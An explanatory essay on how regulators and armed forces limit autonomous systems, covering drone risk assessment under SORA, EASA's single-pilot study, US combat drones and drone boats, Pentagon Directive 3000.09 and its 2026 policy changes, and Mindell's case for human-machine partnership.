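Drone regulators have turned such a ceiling into a procedure. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, wrote the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) with help from companies such as Wing and Zipline. The procedure covers flights that are too risky for the general drone rules but do not need the kind of certification an airliner gets. The ceiling is one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, it is one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly keep clear of each other, and one per billion hours where air traffic controllers separate them.

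The UK CAA's version, *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, explains that these figures keep drones from posing more risk to third parties than crewed aviation does. The ceiling doesn't cover people who take part in the operation, since they can consent to the risk. It also excludes the price of the drone. The purpose of the flight isn't a factor in any of the ten steps, so a drone carrying a defibrillator needs the same assurance as one filming a wedding.

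The ceiling limits how often an operator may lose control of the drone:

highest rate of losing control = one death per million hours / average deaths per loss of control

Suppose one in 1,000 crashes in farmland kills someone, and one in ten crashes in a town does. The operator may then lose control at most once per 1,000 hours over the farmland, but only once per 100,000 hours over the town. By the 3/T rule, demonstrating those rates would take 3,000 and 300,000 hours, respectively, without a loss of control.

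Applicants don't need to do this calculation under SORA because it uses risk classes. Each step on the ground-risk scale stands for roughly a tenfold change in risk. A hypothetical drone has a 3-metre wingspan and a top speed of 35 metres per second, and is too light to break through the roof of a house. Its air risk is class b over the fields and class c over the town, on a scale from a to d.

| Step | Fields | Town |
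|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre, in the densest part | Under 50 | Under 5,000 |
| Ground risk before precautions | 4 | 6 |
| Credit because buildings shelter people | −1 | −1 |
| Final ground risk | 3 | 5 |
| Air risk | b | c |
| Required assurance level, from I to VI | II | IV |

The assurance level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as design, maintenance, training, human error and bad weather.

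Over the town, a well-proven parachute cuts the ground risk from 5 to 3, but the level stays at IV because of the air risk. Keeping the drone within the pilot's sight can lower the air risk from c to b, but without the parachute the level stays at IV because of the ground risk. Both measures together bring the flight down to level II, the same as over the fields. In this case, human supervision reduces the paperwork only if the operator also reduces the danger on the ground.

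The drone over the fields might also fly away towards a town. SORA therefore also covers the surrounding area that the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed (6.3 km in this case), and requires stronger containment if more people live there.

JARUS designed the method for all levels of automation, so a hand-flown drone and a fully autonomous one go through the same steps. This is sensible because a falling drone endangers the people below regardless of who or what was flying it. The classes are crude, though, and valleys with 49 and 51 people per square kilometre fall into different ones. The assurance level is also not a number, as the ceiling is, and meeting the objectives for level IV does not prove that the operator has achieved the failure rate behind it. Development assurance for airliner software has the same gap.

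### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations for airliners, in which two pilots handle takeoff and landing but only one stays at the controls for long stretches of the cruise while the other sleeps. According to EASA, the manufacturers argue that cockpits already have enough automation for this if airlines add new procedures and training. They also see it as a possible step towards flying the whole journey with one pilot. EASA set the condition that these operations must be at least as safe as today's.

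EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In September 2024, researchers ran experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. According to EASA, the experiments measured pilots' workload, situational awareness and decision-making, both in normal flight and when something failed. The aim was to reveal hazards and reach a qualitative judgement. Airliner accidents are too rare for a simulator study of this size to measure differences in accident rates.

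EASA's study of single-pilot operations ended in June 2025 and found that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce: pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking. Before it reconsiders, EASA wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

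On Air France 447, the resting captain took about a minute and a half to reach the cockpit. Under the manufacturers' proposal, one surprised pilot would have been alone for that time. But the accident does not clearly support either side, because two pilots were at the controls and neither recognised the stall.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. FLYER quotes the European Cockpit Association as saying the finding "could not be clearer". The international pilots' federation accepted that the finding was not final but called it a reminder that safety "cannot be compromised for commercial convenience", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The main American union had also opposed the plan. AFM expected Airbus to continue its research (*European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, 2025).

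Both sides have an interest, since unions protect pilots' jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft that cost less to crew. The study found that nobody could show that reduced crews wouldn't crash more often, though it did not find that they would. EASA puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change. That seems right here, because the main benefit would be lower costs, which cannot make up for a shortfall in safety, and keeping the second pilot awake does not deprive passengers of any protection. The case would be harder if the new technology also prevented accidents, but airlines could install it and keep both pilots.

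### Combat drones that are cheap enough to lose

The US Air Force is trying to keep more of its risks among those that an expected-loss calculation can handle. Its collaborative combat aircraft, drones that fly beside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot, should be cheap enough for commanders to accept losing some of them. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October, and the company emphasised that it flew semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*).

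A YFQ-42A prototype crashed in April 2026 because of an autopilot miscalculation. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* traces the fault to a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) describes the aircraft as a total loss but reports no injuries.

This autopilot handles the basics of flying. A separate program, the "AI pilot", turns a person's general directions into manoeuvres, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The crash is therefore evidence about the autopilot, but little about the AI. The YFQ-42A resumed flying after six weeks with corrected software. Meanwhile, ordinary airmen, not test pilots or engineers, had been flying the YFQ-44A in an exercise.

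Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* quotes him as adding that this approach speeds up the programme. He has a point, because a fault that destroys one drone in the desert does much less harm than the same fault would in a squadron flying beside crewed fighters. But one crash cannot show how many other faults remain. If officials treat both clean flights and crashes as signs of success, it is hard to see what result would make them slow down.

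### Drone boats

Testing uncrewed craft can still endanger people. In 2025 a US Navy support boat was towing an autonomous boat when the autonomous boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and others rescued him. Weeks later, in July, an autonomous boat stalled during a test off California, and another hit it at speed and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment.

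The investigation also compares prices. Ukraine's drone boats, which have driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet, cost about $250,000 each, and people steer most of them remotely. The American boats cost up to a few million dollars each, and the US Navy wants them to move in swarms without human command. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M per vessel* (Ceder, 2026) reports an order for 30 larger uncrewed ships, at around $40 million each. Adding 3 percentage points to the risk of loss adds an expected cost per mission of $7,500 for a Ukrainian boat and $1.2 million for one of these ships. A navy that could afford to lose a Ukrainian boat every week would still have to protect the larger ships.

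During the war with Iran in 2026, the United States used drone boats to rescue a helicopter crew in June, attack Iranian targets in July and rescue an F-16 pilot in December (Altman, 2026, *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight Is The Hard Part*). People familiar with the initial review believe that another American fighter shot the F-16 down (Gordon, 2026, *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*). If so, the other fighter's pilot made the mistake and the drone boat helped to limit the harm. The rescues are good evidence that the boats are useful, but weaker evidence that they can make good decisions alone, because a person can also steer them remotely.

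### Ships with nobody to repair them

Software that makes better decisions still cannot do physical maintenance, such as replacing a clogged filter. In *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, Panter and Falcone (2022), a former and a serving US Navy officer, argued that crews do much more than steer. Sailors hear an engine making an odd noise, notice water in the oil, clear weeds from a cooling inlet and push a loose cable back in. A computer that takes over the watch depends on the machinery it monitors for electricity and cooling. A small cooling fault can therefore disable the network that should report it, and then get worse.

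The Mayflower, a research ship, crossed the Atlantic by itself in 2022. Its sensors and learned software worked flawlessly, but it had problems with its electrical power. An earlier attempt had failed because of a metal coupling on the generator.

Having a crew to make repairs can greatly improve a ship's chance of completing a voyage. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a ship suffers a fault serious enough to stop it once per 1,000 hours on average. Without a crew, its chance of completing a 30-day voyage is e^(−0.72), or 49 percent. If a crew could repair nine in ten of these faults, the chance would be 93 percent. In 2021 the US Navy's research office asked industry for a generator that could run for more than 4,000 hours, about five and a half months, without scheduled maintenance.

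The argument applies most to the long patrols that navies hope to give uncrewed ships. Spare engines and simpler machinery would weaken it, and a boat that goes out for a day hardly needs a mechanic. Panter and Falcone add that a ship that reports its faults by radio can reveal its position to the enemy, and that crewed ships may have to come and repair it, which puts people back at risk. Altman quotes Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, as saying in December 2026 that planners' charts never show how to get the boats to the fight and "actually sustain it for months on end".

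### Widening the limits in stages

Operators usually expand autonomy in stages. They start with limits tight enough that a failure would do little harm, and decide in advance what evidence would justify the next step. Once they have that evidence, they relax one limit at a time, such as how far the system may travel or whether it may operate in the dark, so that the cause of any new trouble is easier to find. If trouble appears, they tighten the limits again.

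The combat drones have followed roughly this path. In July 2026 the Air Force carried out the programme's first live-fire test (Stassis, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026). By September, General Atomics' drone was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot gave an Anduril drone high-level directions in flight (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026). The General Atomics drone then fired a missile from its internal bay over the Mojave Desert, but at a digital target, so a wrong choice could not have hit another aircraft (Stassis, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, 1 December 2026).

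Each stage needs more evidence than people tend to expect. A vehicle with a 5 percent chance of loss per mission will complete ten missions in a row about 60 percent of the time, so ten missions without a loss give operators almost no reason to relax the limits. Ruling out a loss rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 missions in a row without a loss.

Evidence from a stage with tight limits also covers only part of the next stage. JARUS states that a drone operator moving beyond the general rules cannot automatically count the safety record of the many drones flying under those rules as evidence, because the new flights happen in riskier surroundings. Three hundred flights in daylight are good evidence that the motors work, but not that the camera can find a power line at night. Widening the limits therefore always adds some new risk, but doing it in stages makes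 it more likely that the first failure will do little damage.

### What pushes operators to move too early

The most obvious pressure on operators comes from rivals. American commanders want swarms of drones to slow a possible Chinese advance on Taiwan, and the weapons expert TX Hammes told Reuters that a system in which decisions usually take years was suddenly expected "to move fast". Waiting is also risky, since a navy without enough drones may have to send people instead.

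Large orders add to the pressure. The Air Force awarded production contracts for the combat drones in June 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*), about four weeks before news of the first live-fire test. The Navy ordered its 30 medium ships in September, a month before *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) reported a first deployment. Buying a vehicle does not commit anyone to giving it wide freedom, and factories need time to start. But an engineer will find it harder to justify another 200 test flights once squadrons are waiting for aircraft that the government has already paid for.

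Successes are also easier to see than near misses. Many people hear about a rescued pilot, but when a boat almost turns the wrong way, the only record may be a line in a log. Wider limits also often benefit one group while putting another at risk, as with airlines and their passengers.

The best protection is probably to give the decision to someone who does not benefit from moving quickly. EASA had no aircraft to sell, so it could tell manufacturers that their evidence was insufficient. The director who set the loss limits for Autosub3 was less independent, since his own centre wanted the data, but he at least set a number before the expedition sailed. After the 2025 boat collision, the Pentagon's technology-buying unit suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with one supplier of autonomy software. The Air Force buys, uses and jointly investigates its combat drones, so it has to restrain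 its own wish to move quickly.

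## What limits do armed forces place on autonomous weapons?

An American military service that wants to field an autonomous weapon must follow Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012. The version reissued in January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons from guided missiles to armed ships without crews, but not mines, cyberweapons or unarmed vehicles. The directive bans no particular weapon, and Breaking Defense quoted a description of the reissue as "not a major policy change".

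The directive sets out the conditions under which a weapon may attack without anyone approving the attack. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves every attack, though many people believe it does. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

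### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used "human operator" instead of "operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

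| Category | Who selects the target | What a person can do once the weapon is active | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A person | Varies, and may be nothing after launch | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage | A Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | Possibly nothing | A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks them |

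A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

A weapon can be autonomous without advanced technology. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), officials said that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A sophisticated weapon can also be semi-autonomous, depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision.

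### What counts as human judgment

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

A person can exercise this judgment before launch. Suppose a commander knows that enemy radars are operating in an empty valley. She sends a drone that may attack only radars within a 20-square-kilometre area for the next half hour. Nobody approves each strike, but she has judged the type of target, the place, the time and the risk to civilians. The Pentagon could approve such a weapon under the directive.

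If the drone could search for six hours, or over a town, her judgment would be much less reliable. Civilians or friendly troops could move into the area after launch, and her decision would still rest on what she knew beforehand. Limits on time and area therefore provide some of the protection that human approval would otherwise provide.

The directive also requires displays that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take, and clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. These rules address the kind of confusion that led a Patriot unit to shoot down the F-18 in 2003.

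### A swarm sent against tanks that scatter

Just Security tests the definitions on a hard case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the swarm arrives, 20 minutes after the sighting, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt them down one by one.

At launch, the attack was semi-autonomous. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. A model of tank is not such a group. If the drones search for anything that looks like that model, they are choosing targets from a general class, which makes them an autonomous weapon.

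The distinction matters because other vehicles may be nearby. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the formation's ten tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Suppose the circle also contains two allied tanks and two whose crews are trying to surrender, and the drones cannot tell the tanks apart. Drones that attacked every tank in the circle would hit ten right targets and four wrong ones. If the swarm had arrived after five minutes, the circle would have covered only about 20 square kilometres and probably contained fewer other vehicles.

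According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the directive would allow the hunt. The wording seems to support a fairly strict answer. The swarm remains semi-autonomous only if it can identify each tank as part of the original formation, perhaps because a reconnaissance drone followed the tanks as they dispersed. Otherwise, an operator must select the targets again, or the service needs the approval required for an autonomous weapon.

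The word "intended" leaves a larger gap. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. A service could describe its swarm as intended only for intact formations and treat an attack on a stray tank as a malfunction. The drones would behave the same way however the service described them. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then attacked a stray tank unlawfully.

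### When communications fail

If the enemy jams the swarm's radio link, no operator can select the targets again. The 2012 directive explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 text has no separate rule for a lost link, but some of its general rules have a similar effect.

A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further instructions. If jamming blocks its communications link, it cannot get instructions and must stop at those limits, but an approved autonomous weapon may keep attacking until then. This is acceptable for the drone over the empty valley because nobody was relying on the link to keep the attack safe.

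The safety of an operator-supervised weapon, by contrast, depends on someone being able to intervene. By definition, operators must be able to stop it even after a failure, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, these definitions imply that a supervised weapon should stop by itself when its supervisor loses contact, though the directive would be clearer if it stated this rule in one sentence.

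### Testing against an enemy

Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. They also have to look for unexpected behaviour, follow the Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and show that they can quickly reprogram the weapon if it does something unintended. After changing the software, they test again to confirm that the safety features still work.

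The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that this does not mean the weapon must never attack. The officials who approve a weapon decide what is acceptable for it, whereas an airliner manufacturer must meet a fixed limit for catastrophic failures.

Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a missile-defence battery that never fired would be useless. But this flexibility makes the evidence hard to judge. If a drone completes 300 test attacks without hitting a wrong target, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its error rate. A force that launched 1,000 such attacks could still hit about ten wrong targets. The bound also assumes that the enemy behaves as the testers did, but an enemy has good reason to look for decoys and tactics that the testers did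 not try.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding:

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
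| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Tests and training have demonstrated it |
| Reliability | A test plan exists | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

"Formal development" starts only after the preliminary design, so a service can experiment with prototypes before the first review. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. If engineers retrain a weapon's learned software every few weeks, someone has to decide each time whether the changes are substantial.

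Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from fast or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

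The exemption for defending bases is for systems like the Patriot, which may have too little time for a human to approve each shot. But it means the officials don't have to review the type of autonomous weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgment.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The rest of the directive still applies, but it sets no time limit on the waiver and does not define urgency. LawAI lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of Congress's 2026 defence act.

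### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can change, not a statute, so a lawful use can include a weapon that selects its own targets, as long as it complies with the law of war.

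One vendor, Anthropic, had contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. When it rejected changes that would have removed these terms, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against it in February and March. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

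The dispute was largely about who may set the limits. The government has a reasonable point, since commanders, not suppliers, answer for the use of force. Troops would also be in danger if a company could disable a system during an operation. But a manufacturer may know better than its customer where its product is unreliable, and the department cannot waive a contract term by itself. A written restriction on use doesn't require a remote off switch, so the government could rule out such switches and still accept restrictions.

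### The June memorandum and the defence bill

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. It also directed agencies to make sure no company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

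The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it also criticises earlier "undue bureaucracy" and calls on agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It leaves the Pentagon to decide whether the senior review is one of those barriers.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability, but he wanted Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

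The deadline for the update was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what a new version would have changed, so some of the 2023 rules may no longer apply.

Congress was working on its own rules at the same time. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which Liang describes as largely supportive of autonomous weapons. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping them by itself. It would also require:

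- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene in an attack or end it
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of which targets the system selected and why
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The record of near misses could be the most useful item, since few people hear about them otherwise. Supervision and manual control are harder to apply. No one can supervise a drone live once it has lost its link, so a strict reading would rule out weapons designed to operate under jamming, while a loose reading would change little. NOTUS noted that the bill did not specify what human judgment would look like.

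The committee also wanted to bar autonomy and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from nuclear targeting. Another provision would have the Pentagon study whether AI makes troops lose essential skills, as Bainbridge's argument would predict. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leave more of the details to the department.

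In the summer the Senate rules faced what Liang called an uncertain path, and their outcome is unclear. The Senate draft also covered a new drone command. At least that part had probably not become law by the end of November, when the Pentagon was still planning for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation on the command.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Each service would set up a component of it, as Myers and Tucker (2026) explain in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. A combatant command directs forces in operations, while the services normally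 recruit, train and equip them. This one would also have "service-like authorities".

The latest plan is in a memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act.

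Bringing scattered drone programmes together could improve safety, because a single headquarters could warn the Army when a fault found in the Navy's boats might also affect its ground robots. But the command's stated mission is to build and sustain uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply. Like the Air Force with its combat drones, it would have to restrain its own wish to move quickly, so independent testers and reviewers would become more important.

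### Are the limits kept?

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about the directive's review process and the weapons that have been through it. The public therefore cannot tell how many weapons the officials have approved or rejected, or how often the deputy secretary has waived the review.

Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon had not directly denied fielding one. This may mean the senior review is a strong deterrent. The services may also prefer to keep weapons semi-autonomous or use the exemptions. For example, the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft would not need the senior review as long as a person selected their targets and they had no autonomous attack mode.

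In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's broader guidelines for responsible AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the guidelines grew out of ethical principles from 2020 and include 64 lines of work. Bot Mutiny reports that 29 of these were incomplete as of April 2026. The working council that coordinates the effort did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and still had no charter. The division responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

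GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including automatic target recognition. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, because officials who have looked for risks are more likely to report some.

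These results don't show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The guidelines come from a memo and are not binding, some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had reported by February. But under the directive, the senior officials must check that any AI in a weapon is consistent with the responsible AI programme, and they will struggle to do so if the programme is unfinished and has few staff.

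Bot Mutiny reports a similar problem at the Air Force, which told GAO that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. The directive requires that the technology in a weapon be transparent to the relevant staff, who must also be able to audit and explain it. A service that cannot see how a supplier trained a model has no obvious way to meet that requirement.

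Independent testing may also become weaker. The Pentagon's operational testing office approves test plans for major weapons and judges the results independently of the services that want to buy the weapons. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, while the Senate draft would have the office check that autonomous weapons work as expected against realistic enemies. In December 2025, *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reported GAO's finding that the Pentagon's testing rules did not describe specific processes for applying leading practices.

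The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### Speed, friendly fire and a treaty

The case for more autonomy is strongest where the enemy jams communications. If jamming cuts off 70 drones out of 100, a force that requires human approval for each attack can use only 30. Letting all 100 select targets more than triples the number it can use, but if one attack in 20 hits a wrong target, five of the 100 attacks will be wrong. That could be tolerable against warships on an otherwise empty sea, but much harder to justify near a town or a friendly unit.

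According to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security, Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets without a link to an operator. In Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators selected the targets, but the drones could continue after losing the signal. The raid suggests that a force can resist jamming without giving up human target selection, at least when the targets are parked aircraft.

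Even without sympathy for the enemy, armed forces have a reason to limit autonomous weapons, because the weapons can endanger their own side. Gallego (2026) warned that an accident with a hastily fielded weapon could lead an allied country to restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an accident, for example by feeding false signals to a drone near allied troops. Careful testing can help an armed force keep its freedom to operate, even if the testing delays a weapon.

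Critics of autonomous weapons want binding international rules, because a government can rewrite its own policy in 90 days. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, proposed in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, including by limiting where and for how long they operate. The American directive similarly limits time and area but does not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

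British policy is closer to the American position than to the Red Cross's. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so Britain, like the United States, does not require a human in the loop for every attack. British ministers have said they do not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but a House of Lords committee found in 2023 that the government had no working definition of them, which makes that statement hard to assess. The American directive, by contrast, has definitions that outsiders can test on a case such as the scattered tanks.

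States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Just Security reports that in 2025 they were still working on a draft text and disagreed about how to define the weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, the year the convention's expert group was due to report to a review conference.

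A treaty would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a drone that waits for an operator's choice into one that makes its own. To detect that change, inspectors would need access to the software or to records of past attacks, and armed forces guard both closely. The target records described in the Senate draft would give some of that evidence to American investigators, but not to foreign inspectors.

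## Will more capable AI make these limits unnecessary?

Operators restrict machines partly because they still make mistakes that a person would catch. That reason may weaken as AI improves. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that people would stay in control anyway. In his view, machines change human work more than they replace it, and they do not progress in a line from remote control to full autonomy. He argued that the most useful autonomous machines still work closely with people.

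### Mindell's evidence

Mindell, a qualified pilot, started out as a junior engineer on deep-sea robots. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes one of them, Jason, which worked on the end of a cable. Jason had barely enough computing power to run its lights, instruments and thrusters, and even when it held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship did the calculation. Ten or twenty scientists, engineers and students could crowd into the control room and argue over the live pictures. Mindell compared Jason to a telescope, something people looked through.

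For decades, engineers had expected fully automated submersibles to be the next step. But according to MIT News' *Robots and us*, better communications made them less useful, because vehicles worked better with even a little contact with people. Mindell found the same pattern in space. Early plans for Apollo treated astronauts as passengers, but they objected and ended up landing the spacecraft themselves. Soviet spacecraft were more automated, and Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that this was mainly because their computers were less advanced. He also cited military drones, which still had crews, and airline pilots, who constantly correct small errors, including those of air traffic controllers.

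Mindell wanted engineers to aim for a "perfect 5", the middle of the ten-level scale that came from Sheridan's undersea work. He meant that an operator should be able to turn the autonomy up or down as the work required, not that a person should approve every action, as at level 5 of the original table.

These cases are good evidence that the most automated machine is not always the most advanced, but they are weaker evidence about the future. People may have stayed in control because machines were too poor at perception and judgement, which better AI could fix, or because people had knowledge, purposes and duties that no machine could take over. Mindell's 30 to 40 examples mostly predate modern machine learning, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. The undersea evidence also applies only where operators have a link to the vehicle, and Jason's cable would have been little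 use 15 km under an ice shelf.

The thesis is also nearly impossible to refute in its broadest form, because it requires only a person "somewhere in the network", and almost any machine has one. Driverless cars are a better test, since Mindell made a definite prediction about them.

### Driverless taxis

Mindell predicted in 2015 that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, for technical and social reasons. He made an exception for places with well-controlled conditions, such as college campuses and Disney World. He also asked who had demonstrated that a fully autonomous car was safer, and at the time nobody had.

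Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. They served 14 American cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and gave about 1.5 million rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October, and Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

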